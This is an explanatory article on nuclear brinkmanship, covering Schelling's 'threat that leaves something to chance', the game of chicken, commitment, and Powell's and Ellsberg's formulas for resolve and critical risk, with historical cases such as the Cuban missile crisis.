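# Brinkmanship as a competition in risk-taking between nuclear-armed states

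## Mutual vulnerability and the problem of credible threats

Brinkmanship is the practice of deliberately raising a shared risk of catastrophe so that the other side in a dispute will give way to end the risk. A catastrophe here is an outcome that each side considers worse than losing the dispute. In the crises that gave rise to the theory, the feared catastrophe was general nuclear war. The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out the central idea around 1960, and the political scientist Robert Powell turned it into mathematical models from the 1980s. Both wanted to know how a state can use threats to get its way against an opponent that could destroy it in return.

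The word "brinkmanship" came before the theory. In January 1956 the magazine *Life* published an interview with John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, about how the administration had kept the peace. As Time reported in *Uproar Over a Brink*, Dulles credited American threats with helping to end the Korean War in 1953, limiting the Communist advance in Indochina in 1954, and holding China off the islands near Formosa (Taiwan) in 1954 and 1955. He called getting to the verge of war without entering it a "necessary art", and warned that "if you are scared to go to the brink, you are lost". Adlai Stevenson, a Democratic candidate for president, told reporters he was shocked that Dulles would play Russian roulette with the life of the nation, according to Time. Stevenson also mocked Dulles for "boasting of his brinkmanship". *Origins of the terms "massive retaliation" and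 "brinkmanship"*, on the website This Day in Quotes, notes that Stevenson is usually credited with coining the word, on the model of "gamesmanship".

Dulles considered an easier case than the one Schelling and Powell later studied. China had no nuclear weapons in those years, although its Soviet ally did, and Dulles could describe deterrence as simply making sure the aggressor knew in advance that it would lose more than it could win. This approach is much harder to use against an aggressor that can inflict the same loss on the state making the threat.

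### Second-strike capability and mutual assured destruction

A state has a second-strike capability if it could absorb a massive nuclear attack and still retaliate devastatingly, which is different from having a large arsenal. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the research institute RAND, complained in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that people confused deterrence with matching the enemy's weapons. One outmoded bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles. The weapons that would survive an attack are the ones that deter it, so in the late 1950s and 1960s the superpowers came to care a great deal about underground silos, submarines and bombers that could take off at short notice.

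By 1967 the United States had many such forces. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, Robert McNamara (1967), then secretary of defense, counted 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers below ground, 656 more launchers on 41 Polaris submarines, and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he estimated that 400 of them delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. He used "assured-destruction capability" to mean the ability to inflict unacceptable damage of this kind even after a surprise attack. A "first-strike capability", in his usage, is far harder to achieve because it requires the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces before they can be launched.

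Neither superpower had a first-strike capability. McNamara said in the speech that the Soviet Union could not acquire one in the foreseeable future, and by his own staff's figures the United States was in a similar position. In a draft memorandum to President Johnson on forces for the fiscal years 1968 to 1972, he estimated that in 1971 the Soviet Union could still kill about 28 percent of Americans after a pre-emptive American strike. He considered building defenses that would keep American deaths very low in any Soviet attack, but rejected the program as very expensive and probably infeasible.

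Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, who opposed mutual assured destruction, put "mutual" in front of "assured destruction" in 1969 to get the acronym MAD, as *In the Shadow of MAD* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2001) recounts. The article gives good reasons to doubt that MAD was ever a plan for fighting a war. William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's aides, called assured destruction "a white lie", meant to fend off an Air Force that had asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, insisted that American planners never targeted cities as such. The theory of brinkmanship depends only on the physical fact that neither side can protect itself from the other's retaliation, not on how these disputes about doctrine are resolved.

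### Why the arsenals do not simply cancel out

Secure retaliatory forces do not end disputes between states, which still want the same territory or want to protect the same allies. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, starts from the puzzle this creates. Each side can inflict more harm than the other could gain from any conflict, so a sufficiently believable threat to do so would make the other back down. But since both sides can make this threat, it is unclear why either should be better placed to use it, or why the two capabilities do not cancel out, leaving each state able to deter only a nuclear attack on itself.

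The puzzle stems from what Powell calls a credibility problem, the difficulty of making an adversary believe a threat that would destroy the threatener if carried out. Suppose the United States announces that it will launch an all-out nuclear attack if Soviet troops seize West Berlin, and they seize it anyway. American leaders then have to choose between losing Berlin and losing both Berlin and most of their own cities. Soviet leaders can foresee this choice before they move, and if they conclude that the United States would hold back, the threat will not deter them, however many warheads the United States has.

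Some threats are easy to believe. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling remarks that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would defend France. He took the national border as a rough dividing line between threats that are believed without argument and those that a government must work to make believable. A threat to retaliate for the destruction of one's own cities is believable because a state in that position has little left to lose. Threats are harder to make believable when they concern allies, distant islands, or disputes that matter a good deal but much less than national survival.

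Under the American doctrine of massive retaliation in the 1950s, Dulles proposed to answer aggression anywhere by striking back "where it hurts, by means of our choosing". But according to the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Remembering John Foster Dulles*, the administration did not match his bold words with equally bold action when East Germans rebelled in 1953 and Hungarians in 1956. A review that President Kennedy ordered in 1961 concluded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the doctrine was neither credible nor morally satisfying. An opponent can also get around a threat of total war by keeping each encroachment too small to be worth a war. Schelling describes these "salami tactics", in which violations grow by degrees.

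### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence means using a threat to stop an opponent from starting something. Schelling coined "compellence" for using a threat to make an opponent do something, such as withdraw, hand something over or stop what it is already doing. Both are forms of coercion, and they differ mainly in who has to move first.

A state that wants to deter an opponent can lay a minefield and wait. The opponent decides whether and when to test it, and the location of the mines usually makes clear what is forbidden. Compelling an opponent takes more, because the state has to start an action that hurts or endangers the opponent and continue it until the opponent complies. It has to set a deadline, because otherwise the opponent can delay forever. It has to specify how much compliance is enough, since, as Schelling points out, "go back" leaves open how far. It also has to make clear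 that the pressure will stop once the opponent complies.

An all-or-nothing threat is nearly useless for compellence. Schelling recalls a scene from the film *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a prisoner's throat to learn where the money is. The prisoner says nothing, and the mate laughs because everyone present knows that a man with a cut throat can't tell them anything. A compellent threat has to involve an action the threatener could bear both to begin and to sustain, and nuclear war meets neither condition.

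In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a failed deterrent threat gave way to a compellent one. The United States had warned the Soviet Union not to put missiles in Cuba, but it did so anyway. Once the missiles were there, the Soviet Union could leave them in place, and Kennedy had to act if he wanted them removed. His naval blockade recovered some of the advantage of a deterrent position because, with the fleet in place, the Soviet government had about forty-eight hours to decide whether its ships should seek a collision. Schelling adds that the distinction between deterrence and compellence can disappear once fighting starts, when each side may be trying both to hold ground and to take it.

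### The game of chicken

The game of chicken is a standard model of this kind of confrontation. Two drivers, A and B, head toward each other on a narrow road. Each can swerve or drive on. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves, both die. The payoffs below are arbitrary except for their order. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
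| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The cell in which A drives on and B swerves is an equilibrium, because A would get 0 instead of 1 by swerving, and B would get −100 instead of −1 by driving on. By the same reasoning, so is the cell in which A swerves and B drives on. The other two cells are not equilibria, because either player could gain by driving on when both swerve, or by swerving when both drive on.

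In each of these two equilibria, exactly one driver gives way, but the table provides no basis for predicting which one. The players are in identical positions, so any argument that A will win applies equally to B.

The difficulty remains even if one side cares more about the outcome. If A's payoff for winning rises to 50 and A's payoff for yielding falls to −50, with B's payoffs unchanged, A has far more at stake. But −50 is still better than −100, so A would still swerve if certain that B would not, and both equilibria survive. There is also an equilibrium in which each driver chooses at random, and there raising A's stakes has the perverse effect of making B more likely to drive on. In the original table, each drives on with a probability of 1 in 100, the rate at which the other is indifferent between swerving and driving on. With the new payoffs, A still drives on 1 time in 100, while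 B has to do so half the time to keep A indifferent. Powell's later work gives the strength of each side's motives a more sensible role by measuring a state's resolve as the largest risk it would run to prevail.

The table also oversimplifies nuclear crises because its bottom right-hand cell treats disaster as automatic when neither side yields. This is true of two drivers who hold their course, but when two nuclear states refuse to yield, war follows only if one of them launches a weapon, which neither would choose to do. The table therefore leaves out the problem of making a threat to launch credible.

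Chicken is best taken as an illustration, since strategists did not derive nuclear strategy from such tables. In *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, the historian Benjamin Wilson (2019) traces Schelling's thinking about stable deterrence to his training in macroeconomic modeling, and quotes his repeated denials that work on security had depended on game theory. Schelling did use simple payoff tables, and in 2005 he shared a Nobel prize for game-theoretic analysis, which he said surprised and somewhat perplexed him.

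### Commitment, and why it fails at the last step

A player can break the tie in chicken by commitment, which means visibly giving up the ability to swerve. Suppose A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. This removes the top row of the table, in which A swerves. B must now choose between −1 and −100, so B swerves. A wins by having fewer options, provided that B sees A throw the wheel away, A has no spare, and B has not just done the same thing.

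Schelling gave real examples of the maneuver, in which one side gives up its ability to retreat and leaves the other with what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision. An army that burns the bridge behind it shows the enemy that it can't retreat. Xenophon placed his Greeks with their backs to an impassable ravine when he expected an attack, but left his enemies a way out when he had to attack them. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, moved a large share of his best troops to Quemoy, an island just off the mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been so difficult that they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to help them.

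The obvious way for a government to commit itself to nuclear war is to give up its own control over the decision. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Some French commentators proposed a legal arrangement to put their country's nuclear force beyond civilian control. Schelling did not think the logic of such schemes absurd. If a state could bind itself to blow up the world in response to some act, and could be sure that its opponent understood this and had its own forces under control, the act would never occur and the state would never have to carry out its threat.

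Schelling thought nobody would believe a threat to respond automatically. Soviet leaders would expect an American government to reconsider and find a way to give them what his children called "one more chance". A government can't prove that it has given up the power to change its mind, as a driver in a game of chicken can by throwing the steering wheel onto the road where the other driver will see it. It also has strong reasons to keep that power, since a false alarm or a misunderstanding would also trigger a truly automatic response. Schelling contrasts governments with a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, who walks safely past the London police because he carries explosives and they believe he would set them off. The chemist's safety depends entirely on that reputation, and Schelling doubted that a government obliged to look responsible could keep up a similar one for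 long.

Schelling thought even extreme threats could have some credibility. On October 22, 1962, Kennedy declared that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba with a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. The declaration fit poorly with his administration's policy of keeping responses proportionate to the provocation, but Schelling found it "not entirely incredible", partly because even a responsible government cannot guarantee its own moderation in every circumstance.

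Strategists looked for threats that would be credible even though deliberately starting a nuclear war would be suicidal. One proposal, which Powell notes received much less attention, was to threaten limited nuclear strikes that inflict damage in stages, each small enough that a government might actually order it. Schelling relied instead on doubt about whether governments can keep a crisis under control. A state that cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose may still be able to threaten to make one more likely.

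## The threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) proposed that a state could get around the credibility problem by threatening a risk of war instead of war itself. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never choose certain destruction over losing a dispute might still accept a 1 percent chance of it, so it can credibly take a step that creates that risk. Both sides then face the risk until one gives way. The threat works if the opponent would rather concede than keep running the risk, even though neither side wants a war or has decided to start one.

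As Schelling defined brinkmanship, the state that creates the risk does not completely control it. He compared the brink to a curved slope and thought people were wrong to picture it as the sharp edge of a cliff. Suppose two climbers are roped together, so that if either falls both die, and one wants to frighten the other into a concession. On a curved slope with loose stones, each step down makes a slip more likely, and neither climber knows by how much. A climber who badly wants the concession might take a step without wanting to die, and the partner then has a reason to concede before the next one. If the ground were firm right up to a cliff edge, walking up to it would achieve nothing, because the partner would know that the climber wasn't going to jump.

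The threatener has to create the danger, not just talk about it. Nobody will believe a passenger who says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," but they may believe one who starts rocking the boat. Similarly, a government can't announce that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure the situation will stay under control. A pilot who buzzes another aircraft, flying dangerously close to drive it away, does this on a small scale. A threat to ram the other plane would not be credible, since both crews would die, but a close pass carries a real chance of an accidental collision.

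### The smallest risk that works

Schelling used a simple model to work out how large the risk should be. A challenger decides whether to seize something that a defender wants to keep. If the challenger holds back, it gets 0 and the defender gets 1. If the challenger seizes it and no catastrophe follows, the challenger gets 1 and the defender gets 0. In a catastrophe, the challenger gets −X and the defender gets −Y. The defender threatens that a seizure will lead to catastrophe with probability π.

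The challenger's expected payoff from going ahead is (1 − π) − πX, which is less than 0 when π is greater than 1/(1 + X). If the catastrophe is 99 times as bad for the challenger as the prize is good (X = 99), any probability of catastrophe above 1 percent deters the challenger.

A threat that succeeds never has to be carried out, but threatening certain catastrophe is still dangerous for the defender because threats sometimes fail. The challenger may not understand the threat, may be unable to stop its own forces, or may want the prize far more than the defender supposed. Let P be the probability that the challenger goes ahead for any such reason. The defender's expected payoff is then (1 − P) − PπY, which falls as π rises, so the defender should choose the smallest π that still deters. Suppose Y is also 99 and P is 10 percent. A threat just above 1 percent is worth about 0.8 to the defender,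 while a threat of certain catastrophe is worth −9, much worse than the 0 it would get by making no threat. With these numbers, no threat above about 9 percent is worth making. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) make the same point in a study of the Cuban missile crisis, writing that without the possibility of error, there would be no apparent upper limit on how damaging an action a state should threaten.

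The result depends on P staying the same whatever the size of the threat. Schelling compared this to a world with two kinds of burglar, those who steal for money and respond to penalties, and those who steal for fun and do not. If opponents instead differ by degree, a larger risk will deter more of them, and the defender has to weigh this gain against the greater danger if the threat fails.

A threat can also go wrong by coming true before the opponent can comply. In Schelling's example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who speeds up and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. For the few seconds it takes the hitchhiker to understand and obey, both are in danger. Schelling assumed that the chance of an accident in this interval is a fraction a of π. Leaving aside the other kind of failure, the driver's expected payoff is 1 − aπ(1 + Y), which is positive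 only if π is below 1/[a(1 + Y)]. If a is one half and Y is 99, π must be under 2 percent, but it must exceed 1 percent to have any effect. If a is 1, no threat is worth making. The driver also needs a range of speeds that are dangerous but not certain to be fatal. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid off the road at sixty, the hitchhiker would know the driver would never reach sixty and could ignore the threat.

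### Chess with a rule for disaster

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling illustrated the difference between certain and uncertain catastrophe with a modified game of chess. Besides a win, a loss or a draw, the game can end in "disaster", which penalizes both players so that each is worse off than if they had lost. Disaster occurs when one player's knight and the other player's queen are both across the center line.

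Suppose first that disaster is automatic. If White's knight is already across, Black knows that moving the queen across will end the game at once in the worst possible way, so Black does not move it. Disaster never occurs between competent players. The rule still affects play, because whoever gets a knight across first keeps the opposing queen at home, but it has the same effect as a rule that forbids the move.

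Now suppose the referee rolls a die when the two pieces are across. If a one comes up, the game ends in disaster. Otherwise play continues, and the referee rolls again after each move until somebody withdraws a piece. Black can reasonably send the queen across to face White's knight, accept a one-in-six chance of disaster, and hope White will retreat before the next roll. White can make the same calculation and stay. Disaster becomes possible even though both players are competent and neither wants it.

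The risk grows with the number of rolls. The chance of avoiding disaster on one roll is 5/6, so the chance of disaster within n rolls is 1 − (5/6)ⁿ.

| Rolls of the die | Cumulative chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 52% |

A player who decides at the outset to hold on for three rolls accepts a 42 percent chance of disaster, but a player who has already survived three rolls faces only a 17 percent chance on the fourth. Deciding one roll at a time therefore makes it easy for the players to run a total risk that neither would have agreed to at the start.

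A queen is much stronger than a knight, but the knight contributes just as much to the danger, because disaster requires one of each and the odds on the die are the same whichever piece arrives second. A player who is losing on the board can therefore create as much shared risk as one who is winning, and has more reason to, since ordinary play offers little hope.

Schelling's argument requires only that neither player can tell beforehand whether a given move will bring disaster. Uncertainty about exactly where the center line ran, or how the referee would interpret the rule, would work almost as well as a die. In a real crisis, false alarms, misread intentions and hurried decisions take the place of the die. The political scientists Pauly and McDermott object in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) that these events don't launch missiles by themselves, since a leader still has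 to choose how to respond.

### Limited war as a source of risk

People often described American troops in Europe as a trip wire, meaning that a Soviet attack on them would set off general war. Such a trip wire resembles the first version of the chess game. It has an effect only if the Soviet Union believes in it, in which case the Soviet Union stops short of the wire. Schelling thought the troops were more like a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of an explosion rising as the attacker advanced. A minefield works the same way. Soldiers can survive a step into it, but every further step adds to the danger, and no distance into it is safe.

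On this view, a limited war puts pressure on an opponent by inflicting casualties and other direct losses, and by raising the risk of general war for both sides. Schelling believed that raising this risk might be the main reason to fight a limited war. He therefore rejected the idea that NATO should judge its forces in Europe solely by whether they could stop a Soviet invasion.

In the 1960s about 12,000 Allied soldiers, 7,000 of them American, were stationed in West Berlin. They were surrounded by East German territory and had no hope of defeating the Soviet army. Schelling wrote of what they could do, "Bluntly, they can die." But their deaths would have obliged the United States to respond, and nobody had settled how. It might have tried to retake the city or carried out a reprisal somewhere else, and the Soviet Union would have responded in turn. The garrison could deter an attack because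 neither government could be confident of stopping the escalation once it began.

Threatening a risk of war rather than certain war also leaves a state better placed if the threat fails. A threat can fail because the opponent can't halt an operation that has gathered momentum, or doesn't fully control the ally carrying it out. A state that threatened certain war must then start one or show that it was bluffing, while a state that threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war can carry out the threat and, as Schelling put it, hold its breath with odds of nineteen to one in its favor.

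Schelling concluded that a side losing a limited war may do better to keep the risk of all-out war moderate but above zero, for example by introducing new weapons or widening the area of combat. This contradicts the usual advice, which is to do everything possible to keep the war limited. He thought that the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky, though this is hard to check, since the Soviet Union might have stayed out anyway. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) describes Russia as having "weakly approximated" Schelling's strategy during its war there.

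Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, formally models the idea that limited war generates risk. In the model, a conventional war between nuclear states may end at any moment in a nuclear exchange, with hazard rate n, or in an ordinary victory, with hazard rate α/[p(1 − p)]. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Here p is the defender's chance of winning the conventional war, and α sets how quickly such wars end. The overall probability that the war turns nuclear is the first rate divided by the sum of the two. If n is 0.01 and α is 0.1, this probability is 2.4 percent when the sides are evenly matched (p = 0.5) and 0.9 percent when the defender is a heavy favorite (p = 0.9). Wars between evenly matched sides are more dangerous because they last longer, which leaves more time for a nuclear exchange to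 start.

In the model, shared risk can also work against the defender. A higher n helps deterrence by making war less attractive to the challenger, but it also makes war less attractive to the defender. This gives the challenger more reason to suspect that the defender would give up the territory rather than fight for it, and the defender may need stronger conventional forces to remain willing to resist.

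Schram's assumptions fit some cases better than others. In the model, a small garrison that an invader overruns in a day creates very little nuclear risk, because the war ends there. Schelling expected the Berlin garrison to deter an attack because he thought the war would continue after the garrison fell. Schram also notes that a fast-moving war might be more dangerous in some respects, since leaders would have to decide quickly, but leaves that possibility to later research.

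### Risk as a by-product and risk as a means of intimidation

States run many risks of catastrophe without engaging in brinkmanship. Schelling compared two ways of creating danger on the road. Ordinary drivers accept some risk of a fatal accident, for themselves and others, because they want to get somewhere. The risk doesn't help them arrive, and they would gladly be rid of it. A road hog drives down the middle so that oncoming cars will pull over. The danger is useful to this driver because nobody would have a reason to make way if there were no chance of a collision.

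One way to tell brinkmanship from incidental risk-taking is to ask what would happen if someone removed the danger and left everything else as it was. A barrier down the middle of the road would please the ordinary driver but defeat the road hog, who relies on the danger of a collision to make others give way. A state that runs a risk only as a by-product of pursuing something else should likewise welcome a safer way to get it. A state engaged in brinkmanship should resist such an arrangement until its opponent has given in, because the danger is its means of pressure.

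A road hog differs from an ordinary driver because the road hog's plan depends on frightening other people into changing course. The difference does not depend on the size of the risk or the number of people in danger. An ordinary driver on an icy night may be more likely to kill someone than a road hog on a dry afternoon, and both know about the danger and choose to go ahead.

A risk can put pressure on an opponent even when it is only a by-product. Schelling imagined that whenever the Soviet Union acted aggressively, the United States put its nuclear forces on alert to protect them from a surprise attack. Alerts make accidents and false alarms more likely, so the risk of war would rise with Soviet aggression and fall with Soviet restraint. The United States might not want this effect or even notice it, but the Soviet Union would still have a reason to behave better, and might well conclude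 that the United States was trying to frighten it.

Schelling added that this sort of threat is not discredited when an opponent defies it and no war follows. Someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has not learned that the game is safe. This is true only if the odds are known. Suppose a government thinks a crisis is equally likely to carry a one-in-six chance of war or no chance at all. After one crisis without a war, it should lower its confidence in the one-in-six figure from 50 percent to about 45 percent. One peaceful outcome is weak evidence of safety, but a long run of them could persuade a government that the danger was never very great.

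### Commitment, bluff and feigned madness

Leaving something to chance may look like committing oneself, bluffing or pretending to be mad, but it differs from each in what the opponent has to believe and in what happens if the opponent refuses to give way.

A commitment works only if the opponent believes the threatener has no choice left, and if it fails, catastrophe follows. A threat that leaves something to chance requires the opponent to believe only that events may get out of hand. If it fails, most likely nothing terrible happens and both sides remain in danger.

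A bluff is a threat that the threatener would not carry out, and defiance exposes it. Schelling thought the popular advice to "keep the enemy guessing" often amounted to bluffing. If a government says that it may or may not retaliate, depending on how it feels at the time, its opponent can work out that it will probably prefer not to. But if the government has put so many troops in or near a threatened country that even it can't be sure of staying out of a fight, the opponent has a real reason to worry.

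A leader who feigns madness tries to convince the opponent that he is willing to choose catastrophe. If the opponent believes him, the actual risk of war could in principle be zero. By contrast, the climber on the loose slope does not have to convince anyone that he wants to die. Pauly and McDermott argue that a sane leader might be carried away by real anger or humiliation, and they distinguish this source of chance from the "madman" strategy.

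Some measures are hard to classify. Schelling discusses proposals to give German troops direct control of nuclear weapons, because they might be less reluctant than Americans to use them, and to let American commanders in the field decide on nuclear use. A government might adopt such a measure only to look bolder than it is. But if it actually hands over authority, it gives up some control over whether war begins, so the risk of war really does increase.

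### A risk that only the other side can stop

In most of these examples, either side can end the danger. The passenger can stop rocking the boat, and either chess player can withdraw a piece. Schelling also considered a purer case, in which the threatener can't stop what it has started. He imagined a small black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and sets off total war if a certain number comes up. The state that builds it shows the Soviet Union how it works and what the odds are. The box will run until the Soviet Union meets the state's demands, and nobody can switch it off before then.

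Suppose that the daily chance of war is 1 percent, and that the Soviet Union would lose 1 unit by conceding and 100 in a war. Waiting a day before conceding raises its expected loss from 1 to 1.99, because there is a 1 percent chance of losing 100 and a 99 percent chance of losing 1. The chance of war reaches 26 percent after a month of refusal and 50 percent after 69 days. In the boat, the other passenger might hold out in the hope that the one rocking it will lose their nerve. With the box, the opponent has no such hope and therefore little reason to delay. Schelling concluded that a more automatic device may be less dangerous, because it gives the opponent less incentive to prolong the crisis as a test of will.

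Suppose a state builds a box that might start a war on any given day and that the state cannot switch off. The box is a threat that leaves something to chance, because nobody decides whether war occurs that day. It is also a commitment, because the state has given up the power to stop it. A state can combine the two because whether the threatened outcome is certain is a separate question from who can call it off. By committing itself to a small risk, the state gets the advantage of a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel, without making a crash certain if the other driver fails to swerve.

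Combining them does not remove every difficulty of commitment. The opponent may suspect that the box has a hidden off switch and wait for the builder to use it. This mistake is less dangerous than it would be with a device that started a war immediately upon defiance, because the Soviet Union could doubt the box for a few days, become convinced, and still concede in time. Real actions also seldom resemble the box closely. Schelling imagined a small European nuclear power that tries to force Soviet troops out of Hungary by sending a missile over the Soviet Union every day, with a random device that may explode its warhead. That country could stop sending missiles whenever it liked, so the Soviet Union would have a reason to wait and see whether it did.

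The box also works only if the other side doesn't have one. If each state builds one and demands that the other give up the same piece of territory, they can't both comply, and neither can end the danger alone. Two boxes that each carry a 1 percent daily chance of war would together create a risk of almost 2 percent a day.

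## Resolve: the largest shared risk a state will accept

The success of a threat that leaves something to chance depends on how much danger each side will accept. Powell calls this a state's resolve and defines it as the largest probability of catastrophe the state would accept if doing so were sure to make the other side yield. A state with a resolve of 10 percent would accept a 9 percent chance of catastrophe to be sure of winning the dispute, but would give in rather than accept an 11 percent chance.

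### The formula

Powell lets a crisis end in one of three ways. The state prevails, which is worth w to it, or it submits, at a cost of s, or events get out of control, at a cost of d. Suppose the state could be certain of winning if it ran a risk r and survived. It would gain w with probability 1 − r and lose d with probability r, while giving in at once would leave it with −s. It should therefore be willing to run the risk if

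w(1 − r) − dr ≥ −s.

Solving for r gives the largest risk that meets this condition:

R = (w + s)/(w + d).

The top of the fraction is how much better winning the dispute is for the state than losing it, and the bottom is how much better winning is than catastrophe. R is close to 0 for a state that hardly cares who wins, and close to 1 for a state that considers losing almost as bad as catastrophe.

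If w is 10, s is 5 and d is 140, then R is 15/150, or 10 percent. At that risk, the state's expected payoff from holding out is 9 − 14 = −5, the same as its payoff from giving in.

| Case | w | s | d | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5 | 140 | 10% |
| Winning is worth more | 20 | 5 | 140 | 15.6% |
| Losing costs more | 10 | 15 | 140 | 16.7% |
| Catastrophe is worse | 10 | 5 | 290 | 5% |

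Adding 10 to the harm from losing raises R slightly more than adding 10 to the value of winning, because a state that values the prize more would also miss out on more in a catastrophe. Fear of losing can produce considerable resolve by itself. A state that would only keep what it has by winning (w = 0), but would lose 15 by giving it up, still has a resolve of about 11 percent.

The formula gives Schelling's threshold for deterring a challenger, 1/(1 + X), when the challenger's payoffs are 1 for winning, 0 for holding back and −X for catastrophe. The formula also gives a sensible answer in the game of chicken, where raising driver A's stakes from 1 to 50 increases A's resolve from about 2 percent to 67 percent.

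R is an upper limit, and a state will usually stop well short of it because it can't be sure that the other side will yield. Suppose the state in the first row of the table sees only an even chance that its opponent will yield, and would have to submit if the opponent held firm. The largest risk worth running is then about 5.3 percent, roughly half the state's resolve. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10 percent, and a state whose own resolve is 10 percent runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent.

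### From critical risk to resolve

The economist Daniel Ellsberg used the same arithmetic in a lecture in Boston in March 1959. The published text, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), describes a game in which a victim can resist or comply, and a threatener can punish resistance or accept it. Suppose the victim gains w if it resists and goes unpunished, loses d if it is punished, and loses s if it complies. It should resist as long as it thinks the probability of punishment is below (w + s)/(w + d), a threshold Ellsberg called the victim's "critical risk". To succeed, the threatener has to make the victim think the risk of punishment is above this threshold. It can do this by making the threat more believable, or by asking for less, which reduces s.

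Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, used critical risk to explain why American threats worked in the Cuban missile crisis, while threats and then bombing failed to make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. He had taken part in American policy-making on both. The Soviet Union could remove its missiles without endangering its own regime, so it would prefer to comply even if it was not very sure that the United States would attack. North Vietnam's critical risk looked much higher, the American threat was much less believable, and the United States could do little to change either. The Vietnam case was not brinkmanship between nuclear powers, because North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, but it shows that a far weaker state can be harder to coerce than a stronger one.

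Ellsberg's critical risk and Powell's resolve have the same formula but refer to different events. Ellsberg considered the chance that the threatener would choose to carry out its threat. That chance is close to zero when both states have second-strike capabilities, so a victim with almost any critical risk would resist. Powell's r is instead the chance that events will get out of control.

The political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing made critical risk part of a broader theory of crises in their 1977 book *Conflict Among Nations*. They defined it as the greatest risk of war a party will accept in standing firm. According to *The Deterrence Project*, they tested several theories and models of bargaining against sixteen case studies.

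A state can use its critical risk to decide what to do once it has estimated the chance that its opponent will stand firm, but the critical risk gives it no way to make that estimate. This gap is serious because the opponent's choice depends on its own estimate of what the state will do. Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, filled the gap by modeling a crisis as a sequence of moves under incomplete information and finding its equilibria, in which each side's beliefs about the other must be consistent with how the other plays.

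Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, modeled each state as uncertain of the other's resolve and overturned two conclusions that had seemed to follow from critical risk. Several earlier analyses held that the state with greater resolve would prevail, but in Powell's model the less resolute state sometimes prevails. Many models also suggested that a state would be less likely to escalate against a more resolute adversary, but Powell found that some states are more likely to do so. He also found that a state can be worse off for having greater resolve.

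### Resolve and the appetite for risk

The formula has no separate term for boldness, or a liking for gambles, because the utilities w, s and d already reflect a state's attitude to risk. Utilities are numbers that describe preferences among gambles as well as among certain outcomes. One standard way to measure the utility of an outcome is to find a gamble between something better and something worse that a person considers exactly as good. Resolve is a measurement of this kind. A state with a resolve of 10 percent considers giving in exactly as good as a gamble with a 90 percent chance of victory and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Adding a term for boldness would count the state's attitude to risk twice.

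A cautious state can therefore have more resolve than a bold one if it has more at stake. Suppose two states rate their losses on a scale from 0 for winning to 100 for catastrophe. The cautious state feels large losses disproportionately, so the harm it feels is the square of the loss. The bold state is relatively unmoved by large losses, so the harm it feels is the square root of the loss. If the cautious state rates defeat in the dispute at 40, its resolve is 1,600/10,000, or 16 percent. If the bold state rates defeat at only 1, its resolve is 1/10, or 10 percent. Boldness still matters when the stakes are equal, since the bold state's resolve would be 63 percent if it also rated defeat at 40.

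Recklessness is different from resolve. A reckless government ignores or misjudges the danger. A government with a resolve of 5 percent may go ahead with a blockade because it thinks the chance of war is 2 percent, when the true figure is 20 percent. It has then run four times the risk it would knowingly accept, although its resolve is still 5 percent.

Powell applied this distinction to "rogue states", which some American officials had described as impossible to deter. He saw little evidence that their leaders would rather suffer nuclear retaliation than back down. He preferred to define a rogue as a state that is more determined to prevail than an ordinary one and will accept a greater risk to do so. Such a state has a high R, but there is still a limit to the risk it will accept.

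Resolve also varies from one dispute to another. Powell expects the government of a small nuclear state to accept more risk to stay in power than the United States would accept to overthrow it, because that government would lose nearly everything if defeated. The same government might have much less resolve in a dispute over fishing rights.

Military strength is not in the formula, but it can change the quantities that are. In Powell's example, a missile defense that reduces the expected damage from a nuclear attack by a fraction e makes the state behave as if its resolve were (w + s)/[w + (1 − e)d]. With the original numbers, halving that damage would raise this "effective resolve" from 10 percent to about 19 percent, without making the state care any more about the dispute. Extra warheads have no such effect unless they reduce the damage the state would suffer, make the catastrophe worse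 for its opponent, or change what either side would gain or lose in the dispute.

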